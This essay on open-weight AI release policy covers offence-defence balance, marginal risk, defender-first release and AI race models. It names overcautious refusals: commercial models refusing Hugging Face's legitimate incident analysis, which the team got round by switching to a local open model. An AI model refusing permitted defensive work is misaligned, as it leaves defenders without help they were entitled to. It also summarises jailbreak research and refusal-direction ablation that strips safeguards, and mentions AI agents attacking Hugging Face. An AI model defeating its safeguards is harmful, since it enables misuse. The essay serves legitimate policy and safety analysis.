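Even loyal and well-organised AI agents can protect people only from attacks that somebody can stop. Stronger models for everyone make the world safer if defence is easier than attack, despite a few malicious owners, but if attack is easier, one malicious owner may do damage that millions of well-meaning owners cannot repair. The *offence-defence balance* describes whether a given increase in capability for everyone helps attackers or defenders more. It can differ between hacking and biology, so one answer may not fit every model or kind of attack.

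### The open letter and Amodei's reply

The companies that signed Microsoft's July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argued that openness helps defence. They reasoned that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with comparable capabilities to detect attacks, simulate them and respond, and that open models let many separate teams find and repair weaknesses. Three days later, Nvidia launched an alliance that called open models "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

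Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with much of the letter in a statement that Anthropic published. But he rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". He worries, for example, that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to hurry COVID-19 vaccines into use, as an example of how long defence takes.

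The signatories wrote that open models "broaden defensive capability", but they did not compare this gain with what attackers would gain, so they never quite made the claim that Amodei rejected. They needed that comparison because a release could help attackers much more than defenders. They also needed to explain why a developer should give the model to everybody rather than only to defenders.

Commercial interest doesn't fully explain who took which side. Anthropic sells access to closed models and did not sign the letter, but Google and OpenAI, which Axios notes also offer mostly closed models, both signed.

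### What happens when both sides improve

Better AI makes both attackers and defenders more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who benefits when both sides put more resources into a conflict. One of their two main examples is the search for *zero-days*, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants the flaws repaired as a single defender.

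Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* at random and the defender finds *D*. The defender has missed a fraction (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N* of all the flaws, so the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

If both sides find the same number of flaws, the attacker's supply of zero-days grows until each side has found half of all the flaws, then falls to zero. When both sides have found only a few flaws, they have mostly found different ones, which helps the attacker. Later, the defender has found so many that the attacker has few left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

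The table shows this calculation for a program with ten flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. The last column gives the results if defenders repair only half of the flaws they find before an attacker can use them.

| Flaws that each side finds | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair everything they find | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair half |
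|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

Better tools for finding flaws favour defence in the long run only if defenders can also repair most of what they find. If repairs are slow, the attacker keeps gaining until there is nothing left to find. The theory, summarised in War on the Rocks, predicts that the defender will eventually discover every flaw. That prediction also requires programmers to stop adding new flaws faster than defenders remove old ones.

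Another assumption is that the two sides search independently. If they use similar tools, they will find more of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favours the defender. As the previous section explained, copies of one model may be poor at catching each other's mistakes, but here their similarity would help, because a defender who downloads the attacker's model is more likely to find the flaws that the attacker finds.

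Human researchers seem to have rarely found the same software flaws as one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find. If he is right, fixing those flaws takes little away from attackers, and more searching by both sides would strongly favour offence. The best data Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of supported Rescorla, though not conclusively, and dated from before AI systems did much of the searching.

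More investment doesn't always favour defence in the end. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that fires one missile at each missile attacking it. If every defensive missile has an 80 per cent chance of success and both sides fire ten, two attacking missiles get through on average. If both sides fire a hundred, twenty get through. A wall of defensive missiles around the ship might reverse the trend, but the missiles would probably interfere with one another.

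The software's defender can eventually cover every point of attack, but the ship's defender probably cannot. Although Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, the same test of whether defenders can cover every point of attack suggests why biology worries Amodei. A vaccine can protect people against one virus, but full coverage would mean protecting nearly everyone in advance against every virus an attacker might choose. Measures that work against many pathogens at once, such as filtering indoor air, would come closer to full coverage.

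### When one attacker is enough

Defenders who stop most of the worst attacks may still fail to prevent disaster. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

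Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments try to keep the discovery secret, but other scientists repeat it, and confiscating all the world's glass or batteries proves nearly impossible. The materials for real bombs are difficult and expensive to produce, but nobody knew this before physicists investigated. Alexander's hypothetical 1920s bomb made from car parts illustrates a similar danger.

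Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution reliably solves global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

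A technology can be dangerous because it is very easy to use or because a single use is very destructive. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people could make a small nuclear bomb in a year. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after one release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

The number of people with access matters most for technologies like that pathogen. Suppose each holder of a model has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The formula in the first section for the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, then gives these results:

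| Holders | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 million | 63% | More than 99.9% |

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy, and that no punishment would deter them. But besides a motive, an attacker needs skill and materials, must avoid detection while preparing, and must overcome whatever defences exist.

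Suppose a million people hold the model and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year. If every attempt succeeded, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be about 63 per cent. But if only one attacker in ten has the necessary skill, half of those can get the materials, half of those escape detection, and half of the remaining attacks overcome the defences, the chance falls to about 1.2 per cent. If a better model gave eight attackers in ten the skill, the chance would rise to about 9.5 per cent.

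These numbers are invented, but they show that publishing a model is only one influence on the result. Governments can also make materials harder to get. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. A model would undermine such controls only if it helped attackers get around them.

The calculation also treats the one-in-a-million figure as known. If the true chance were one in a billion, the yearly risk from a million holders would be only 0.1 per cent. It also assumes that attackers act independently, although one well-publicised attack could inspire others. The calculation is a good reason to ask how many people will hold a dangerous capability, but it cannot give a reliable probability for any real model.

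Bostrom's argument also gives only limited support for keeping models closed. He calls censorship "at best a stopgap", because others can rediscover dangerous information. A dangerous technology can also be a threat when only a few hold it. If each of two states could safely destroy the other by striking first, fear might lead either to attack, even if neither had unusual motives. Bostrom thinks a general solution would need far more surveillance within countries and much stronger international governance. He says almost nothing about the dangers of those measures, which he leaves for a fuller assessment.

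### Developing defences first

A less drastic response is Bostrom's principle of *differential technological development*, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first. The order matters even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible, because a vaccine is more useful if it arrives before the disease.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related proposal called *d/acc*, which he describes as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025). He is enthusiastic about most technology but worries that superintelligent AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity if people build it the wrong way. He therefore wants faster progress overall, especially in technology that makes defence easier. He also wants this progress to be decentralised,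 whereas Bostrom's general solution requires strong central authorities.

Buterin's proposal gives advocates of open-source AI an option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Developers could publish a tool that repairs software and withhold one that writes attacks. But a general model may do both, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it.

*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* objects that technologies have no fixed balance between offence and defence. For example, a state that can shoot down its enemy's ballistic missiles has less to fear from retaliation and may be readier to attack, so missile defence can be very destabilising. On this view, peace depends mainly on politics. But the post makes a partial exception for AI and especially for biotechnology, where it describes some defensive acceleration as very promising if done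 carefully. The missile example also concerns rival states, and it doesn't carry over to defences like air filters, which give nobody a reason to strike first.

Maxwell Tabarrok argued that new technology rarely changes the balance between offense and defense much, partly because death rates in conflict show no long-run trend. In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, Cullen O'Keefe agreed that the lack of a trend suggests an interesting kind of stability, but replied that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Few people may die even when attack is easy, if nobody wants to attack or everybody fears retaliation. For example, a long peace between nuclear powers doesn't show that either could stop the other's missiles.

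### What one more release adds

People who want to misuse AI already have textbooks, search engines and older models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues therefore argued that researchers should judge an open model by its *marginal risk*, which is the risk its release adds beyond that of existing tools.

This test prevents critics from blaming a model for information that anyone can find in a library. But researchers must first agree on what attackers could do without the model, and Zhang notes that this baseline is often hard to establish. Each release also changes the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each increased the risk by 5 per cent, each increase would look small, but together they would raise the risk by 63 per cent.

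The marginal risk of a release also depends on who already has a substitute. Commey (2026) models this mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. If a developer withholds its weights, sophisticated attackers such as states and organised criminals may steal them, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. Hospitals and volunteer programmers may have none of these options, so withholding could delay defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

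Commey assigns each group a rate, λ, at which its members acquire an adequate substitute. The chance of acquiring one stays constant over time, so the average wait is 1/λ years. His illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

After *t* years without a release, a member of the group still has no substitute with probability *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. A release gives everyone the model, so it adds capability only for those who would otherwise lack it. If the model is worth one unit of capability to each group, the expected gain is also *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. After one year, the results are:

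| Group | Rate per year | Chance of having a substitute without a release | Expected capability added by a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no other route | About 0 | About 0% | Close to 1 |

In this model, restriction gives sophisticated attackers better access than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster. In that case, releasing an AI model that is equally useful to both adds more capability for defenders. If defenders find substitutes faster, a release helps attackers more. For example, if attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, the gains from release would be about 0.82 for attackers and 0.22 for defenders.

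Even if attackers acquire models faster than defenders, that alone does not justify release. A model may be more useful for attack than for defence, or the same capability may let an attacker do more harm than it lets a defender prevent. Nobody can reverse the release if it turns out badly. Opportunists also gain more than either of the other groups, as the last row of the table shows, and this is a serious problem for openness. They may be less competent than a state's hackers, but the more of them have the model, the more likely it is that at least one will do harm with it.

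That row assumes that opportunists would never get a comparable model elsewhere, but they could simply wait for another company to publish an equally capable open model. If the wait averaged five months, which is within the range of lags measured in 2026, Commey's formula implies that only about 9 per cent of them would still lack a substitute a year after one model was withheld. The figure of nearly 1 is realistic only if almost all developers withhold such models. One company may therefore be right that its own release adds little, even though the combined effect of all the companies' releases is large.

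### Commey's comparison of four policies

Commey uses a fuller version of the model to compare four policies for handling a new AI model. Each policy's score combines its benefits, its expected harm and any irreversible loss. He tests 2,048 combinations of assumptions and records which policy does best in each.

| Policy | Score with the starting assumptions (higher is better) | Share of combinations in which it does best |
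|---|---|---|
| Controlled access through the developer's service | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards immediately | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions immediately | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages depend on the range of assumptions Commey chose to test, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. When he widened that range, controlled access did best in 32.3 per cent of cases and immediate release with safeguards in 33.4 per cent. When he narrowed it, controlled access did best in only 7.7 per cent.

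The conditions under which each policy does best are more informative than the shares. Minimal restrictions do best when opportunists do very little harm, because safeguards then prevent little and still hinder defenders. As opportunistic misuse becomes more serious, the best policy becomes open weights with safeguards, and then giving defenders a period of access before release. Permanent control does best when misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

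The debate about diffusion may overstate the importance of how quickly attackers find substitutes. Controlled access was best in 25.3 per cent of the combinations with the slowest attackers and in 12.9 per cent of those with the fastest. The level of opportunistic misuse made a larger difference, raising that share from 2.5 per cent at the lowest level to 38.2 per cent at the highest. The assumed benefits of openness also had a large effect. Showing that foreign states will soon have the same model therefore settles only part of the question.

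Safeguards help in Commey's model even though sophisticated users can remove them from open weights. He starts by assuming that they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and make defensive work 13 per cent less effective. Many people who might misuse a model casually may not bother to remove them. But once one person publishes a copy without safeguards, others can download it, so safeguards might deter less misuse over time.

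All the rates, benefits and harms in the model are illustrative. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured well enough, including the time attackers need to get a substitute and the harm done by people who could cause it only after a public release. The model helps identify which facts a decision depends on, but it cannot determine which policy suits a particular release.

### Giving defenders a head start

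In a *defender-first release*, a developer gives selected defenders access to a model before releasing it widely. Security researchers do something similar when they report a flaw privately to the software's maker and allow time to fix it before publishing it. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it, and Commey calls this the standard example of using time as a tool of release policy.

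Early access helps only if defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years. The probability that defenders finish in time is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

The table compares Commey's starting assumptions with a case he uses as a warning, in which defenders are slow and attackers fast.

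| Length of the head start | Defenders take 5 months on average, attackers 13 | Defenders take 2 years on average, attackers 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 11% |

A longer head start soon stops helping, because attackers may find a substitute however long the developer waits. In the second case, changing the release date would make almost no difference, and defenders would gain much more from help with testing and installing repairs. Commey therefore recommends tying early access to concrete results, such as tested repairs and protected systems, instead of a date.

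The lag between closed and open models already gives something of a head start to defenders with access to the best closed models. If attackers had to wait five months on average and defenders also needed five to prepare, about half the defenders would be ready first. But Commey warns that the lag between releases doesn't measure how long an attacker needs, since a thief might get the model sooner and a less capable criminal might need longer to learn to use it.

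Coverage matters as much as speed. A bank with its own security team may get early access, while a small hospital or the volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not. Giving access to a selected group can replace broad access only if the group's work protects most of the people at risk.

OpenAI limits access to the full hacking capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, as it does with GPT-6 Cyber. This gives some defenders an advantage, but access remains controlled unless OpenAI later publishes the weights. OpenAI also decides who counts as a defender.

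### Hacking

The most direct evidence that defenders can need an open model comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Commey, Hugging Face's response team tried to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first sent the material to leading commercial models, which refused requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face attributed the refusals to safeguards that misclassified its defensive work as an attack.

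The team then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. This also kept the evidence of the attack, some of it sensitive, away from outside companies. The Atlantic Council, an American research institute, cites the case to argue that risk does not depend simply on whether a model is open or closed, or American or Chinese. The attacking agents ran on an American company's closed models, while the defenders used an open Chinese one.

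The case supports the letter's claim that defenders need models they can run themselves. It is weaker support for publishing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for this work despite being months behind the best closed ones. The analysis helped Hugging Face understand the attack, but it does not show that an open model would have prevented it. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long they take to overcome.

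Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on commercial models and preparing a trusted model on one's own computers for work that those models refuse. Commey adds two ways to give defenders this access without a public release. A developer could give selected organisations a private copy, or a commercial service could offer identified responders an emergency mode and record their use of it. Both would have to be ready before an attack, and an organisation that nobody had thought to include would still need an open model.

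AI may also favour attackers in hacking for some time. Zhang points out that defenders must guard every route, while an attacker needs only one to succeed. Unreliable AI tools are also a bigger problem for defenders, who cannot fully trust them on important systems, than for attackers, who can usually try again after a mistake. In an early poll that Zhang cites, experts leaned towards expecting attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term.

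After finding a flaw, attackers must still choose a target, get into it, stay there and avoid being caught. Defenders must write a fix, test it and distribute it, and the fix protects users only once they install it. The speed of this defensive process determines which column of the earlier table on software flaws is closer to reality.

Governments have begun trying to speed up repairs. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI, ranks them by importance and passes them to the people who must repair them. Commey notes that the announcement contained no figures on how quickly repairs followed. Without such figures, a large number of newly discovered flaws could mean that defence is improving or that the list of unrepaired flaws is growing.

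### Biology

In biology, the dispute is mainly about how much physical work remains once people have a model's instructions. Defenders can use AI to design a vaccine sooner, but they must still test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people. Attackers must also do laboratory work, and if that work is hard enough, better instructions will help them little. Amodei fears that attackers' physical work will become quick and cheap while defenders' remains slow.

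The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Some could use language models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with the models and 7 per cent of those without them completed the whole process, so the trial found no sign that the models helped novices to finish it.

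This trial is good evidence against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 could turn almost anyone into a bioweapon maker, but poor evidence that they gave no help, because only four or five people in each group finished and it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also tested novices, and a model might be more useful to someone with laboratory training who lacks one piece of knowledge.

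The models in the trial are also out of date. Open-weight models lag closed ones by three to seven months, so the best open-weight models of late 2026 should be more capable than the closed models the novices used. The result is therefore better evidence of the marginal risk of models that are already public than of the risk of the next release.

Tests that involve no laboratory work are more worrying. Zhang reports that OpenAI ran a test of practical biological knowledge before its open-weight release of August 2025, and that the best models, some of them open, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that its release could add new biological capabilities, but it published the model. A good score shows that a model can explain how to solve a laboratory problem, but the novices' trial suggests that many people cannot put such advice into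 practice.

Amodei wants tests before release to determine whether a model is too dangerous, and the letter's signatories also favoured rigorous evaluation. Existing tests may not be able to determine this. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still withdraw that model if it proved dangerous, but the developer of an open-weight model has to decide whether to release it on the same uncertain evidence and cannot withdraw it afterwards.

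## Does openness leave developers less time for safety?

A developer unsure whether a new model is safe could test it for longer, but its competitors would keep working. Alexander argued in 2015 that publication helps a careless developer overtake a careful one. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) develops this argument and weighs it against the benefits of openness. His answer depends on what a developer shares and when.

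### How sharing narrows the lead

Bostrom mainly considers developers who promptly release their source code and publish their scientific ideas. If every developer has the same code and ideas, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the frontier and the leader will have a smaller lead.

A team with a small lead risks losing it by pausing to work on safety. Bostrom supposes that a team needs six months to design, install and test controls once the rest of its AI works, because the controls depend on the details of that system. A team that is a year ahead can do this and still finish first, but one that is two months ahead must either skip the work or let a competitor pass it. The more competitors there are, the more likely one is to go ahead without adequate controls. A small lead also makes it harder for a team to accept controls that weaken its system.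 If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a team with a large lead could use the slower one while looking for better controls.

Sharing also makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI, which was Musk's reason for favouring it. But it may help a small group build the decisive system. Bostrom gives a simple formula for this, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose an AI requires three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding each. A team of ten such researchers has a 65 per cent chance of finding each, so it is about 276 times as likely to find all three. If others have already published two of the ideas, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to find the last one.

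Bostrom concludes that a closer race is probably bad on balance if the goal is to minimise existential risk, but that it looks better if the main concern is people alive today. A close race makes it more likely that everybody gets some share of an enormous gain, and for one person a small share might be almost as good as a large one. People who agree on the facts could therefore still disagree about openness because their priorities differ.

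### Bostrom's verdict on each kind of openness

| What the developer shares | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and science | Good in the near term, risky close to advanced AI | It spreads useful technology now, but may later cost the leader its chance to pause |
| Data | Much the same as code and science | Some datasets raise privacy problems, and many are useful for only one application |
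| Safety techniques and analysis of risks | Good, if they reveal little else | Other developers can use them, and outsiders can improve them |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but competitors may race harder |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Rivals may trust a project more if they expect to gain from its success |

The timing of openness matters most for code and science. If advanced AI is far off, whatever a developer could publish today will probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so keeping it secret gains little. A project could therefore start open and close later, which is roughly what Sutskever had proposed to Musk. Bostrom points out that this gives up one of the main attractions of openness, because early openness doesn't commit a developer to sharing the benefits of advanced AI if it can stop sharing when it matters most.

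Published weights don't fit neatly into any row of the table. They leave out most of what a competitor needs to train a stronger model, so Bostrom's argument applies more directly to training methods than to weights.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already built a mathematical model of such a race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has three other main quantities:

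- **Capability, *c*.** This is a team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than willingness to take risks.
- **Safety, *s*.** Each team chooses a level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **Enmity, *e*.** This measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

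The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to all. Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1.

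1. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.2. The weaker team could beat that with a safety level just below 0.3, which would give it nearly a 30 per cent chance of success. It gains nothing if the stronger team wins, so it would cut its precautions and overtake.
2. To prevent this, the stronger team lowers its own safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.5. The weaker team could only match that by taking no precautions at all, which would guarantee a disaster.
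3. The stronger team therefore wins with a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

The leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If published research raised the weaker team's capability to 0.7, the gap would shrink to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise to 90 per cent. Lower enmity reduces the risk. With the original gap and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40 per cent.

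The next table averages over all the capabilities the teams might have, with *μ* set to 1. It uses the numbers of teams and levels of enmity that Armstrong and colleagues plot.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
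| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk usually rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and it is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. More teams can reduce the risk only when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. For example, with *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut their precautions in this case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

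Openness could also lower the risk in the model by reducing the enmity between teams, *e*. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the risk for a given number of teams depends only on the spread of capabilities divided by the enmity, *μ* ÷ *e*. If sharing halved both, the risk for two teams in the table's first row would stay at 67 per cent. The model doesn't show whether sharing would reduce the spread or the enmity more in practice.

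### When the winner doesn't take everything

These results depend most on the assumption that the first team to finish takes everything. The race ends when one team succeeds or causes a disaster, and the losers' precautions make no difference. That assumption would be realistic if the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage. But AI companies have often overtaken one another since 2024, and those in second or third place still sell their models.

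*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a different rule, under which teams divide a fixed market benefit in proportion to their speed. Suppose that ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, but that the team loses its benefit if a disaster follows. Two careful teams would each get half the market, while a team that ignored safety against a careful rival would get 60 per cent. In a single round, ignoring safety would raise its expected benefit only if the chance of disaster were below about 17 per cent. If the faster team took the whole market, that threshold would be 50 per cent, so sharing the market reduces the incentive to ignore safety but doesn't remove it.

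If many developers have comparable systems, one that pauses loses sales but keeps some influence over the future. Its pause also protects people less, because the other developers' systems keep running. The total risk depends on every developer's precautions and on whether the careful developers can contain a careless one's failure.

The model also assumes that precautions always slow developers down. But some safety work makes a product more useful, for instance by making it follow instructions reliably, and competition may encourage that kind of work.

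*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied how people choose between safe and unsafe development during a race, and found that falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. In Armstrong's model, a close follower makes the leader less careful. If being behind makes people careless, publication could make followers more careful by helping them catch up. An idealised game is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that publication affects followers' care as well as the leader's.

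Newer theoretical work gives little support for a simple rule about openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) model a winner-takes-all race in which competitors choose how much of their work to publish, including partial choices such as open weights. They prove that when each choice is simply open or closed, determining whether the race has a non-trivial equilibrium is NP-hard in general. No known fast method works for every case, so the best choice for one developer may depend on the details of all the others.

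### Safety research by outsiders

Bostrom also gives reasons why openness might help safety more than capability. A team gets less objective feedback about its AI's safety than about its performance, so it can easily fool itself about how safe the AI is. Outsiders could correct this bias. They may also be more willing to work on safety, since everyone benefits from it, while a company's own staff have stronger private reasons to improve performance.

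Some safety research needs a model's weights. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used the internal calculations of open-weight models to find strings of text that made the models answer harmful requests. The same strings also worked on some closed models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that a pattern of internal activity in each one largely controlled whether it refused a request. Blocking the pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers could not have done this through an ordinary commercial service, which returns only text.

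Both discoveries help developers understand how safeguards fail, but they also help people defeat those safeguards. Arditi's method lets anyone with a model's weights cheaply remove its refusals.

Other research has succeeded without published weights. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the closed model GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also worked without weights, using transcripts that OpenAI gave them. But researchers need the company's permission for this kind of access, and the company may refuse critics.

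The need for outside research is a good argument for publishing capable models, but a weaker one for publishing the most capable. Researchers can study many basic questions on a model that is several months old. They would need the newest models to study behaviour that appears only in those models, but a developer could give selected researchers the weights privately.

### Removing the prize

If everybody could have advanced AI, nobody would gain much by building it first. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* argues this with a simplified calculation in which customers pay a company only for how much its model beats the best free, open model. Suppose the company's model is worth 10 a month to customers, the best open model is worth 8, and the company could train one worth 14. Upgrading would bring in an extra 4 a month, or 48 over a year. If the company expects an open model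 worth 12 to appear after four months, upgrading would bring in only 32 extra over the year.

So the expected open release reduces the reward for racing by a third. But if the company doesn't upgrade, it earns nothing after the fourth month, which might make it hurry more. A commenter on the post added that open models could encourage governments to race. A government that had given up on catching up might start spending heavily once an open model brought its researchers near the frontier.

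Developers can also make losing the race less painful without sharing any technology. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on Armstrong's model to propose a *windfall clause*, a promise by developers to share any extraordinary profits they later earn from AI. Bostrom suggests that competitors could own stock in one another or do joint research. These measures would lower enmity without narrowing the leader's technical lead, so the argument about the prize supports sharing the gains from AI at least as strongly as it supports sharing models.

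### Using a lead to protect others

A leader can also use its time to let others prepare for its model. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a laboratory that decides how long defenders should have a new model before attackers get it. An attacker must find a software flaw and write a program to exploit it, while a defender must find the flaw, write, test and release a fix, and then wait about nine weeks for it to reach all users.

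A panel of simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the chance that different models would complete each step in a week. For one flaw, the estimates imply these average times when the old model is Claude Opus 4.6 and the new one is Claude Mythos Preview:

| Who has the new model | Attacker can exploit the flaw | Defender releases the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
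| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving everyone a new AI model at the same time saves the attacker more time than the defender, and the defender gains an advantage only with a head start. In the full model with two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. The length of that head start depends on an assumed penalty for delay, and the estimates come from a language model's judgement of benchmark results.

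The model by Landolt and colleagues leaves out competition between laboratories and keeps attackers one generation behind throughout the head start. Open models trailed closed ones by about four months on average in early 2026, so a competitor could publish a comparable model before 168 days had passed. Commey's model does allow attackers to find a substitute during the head start.

### Can a slowdown survive open followers?

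In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower AI development. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Later that month, American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors.

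Suppose the leading companies slow down while open developers are four months behind. The table shows how long the open developers would take to catch up at different speeds relative to the frontier's earlier pace.

| Speed of open developers | If the leaders stop | If the leaders go at half their earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 months | 8 months |
| 75% | 5.3 months | 16 months |
| 50% | 8 months | Never |

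Nobody has measured how fast open developers would progress on their own. They have kept up with fast-moving leaders, but partly by distilling the leaders' models and learning from their releases which methods work. If the leaders stopped releasing models, open developers would have less to copy. The leaders may also have finished models that they haven't released, which would extend their lead by a few months. Bostrom's six months of safety work might just fit within that lead, but a pause of several years would not.

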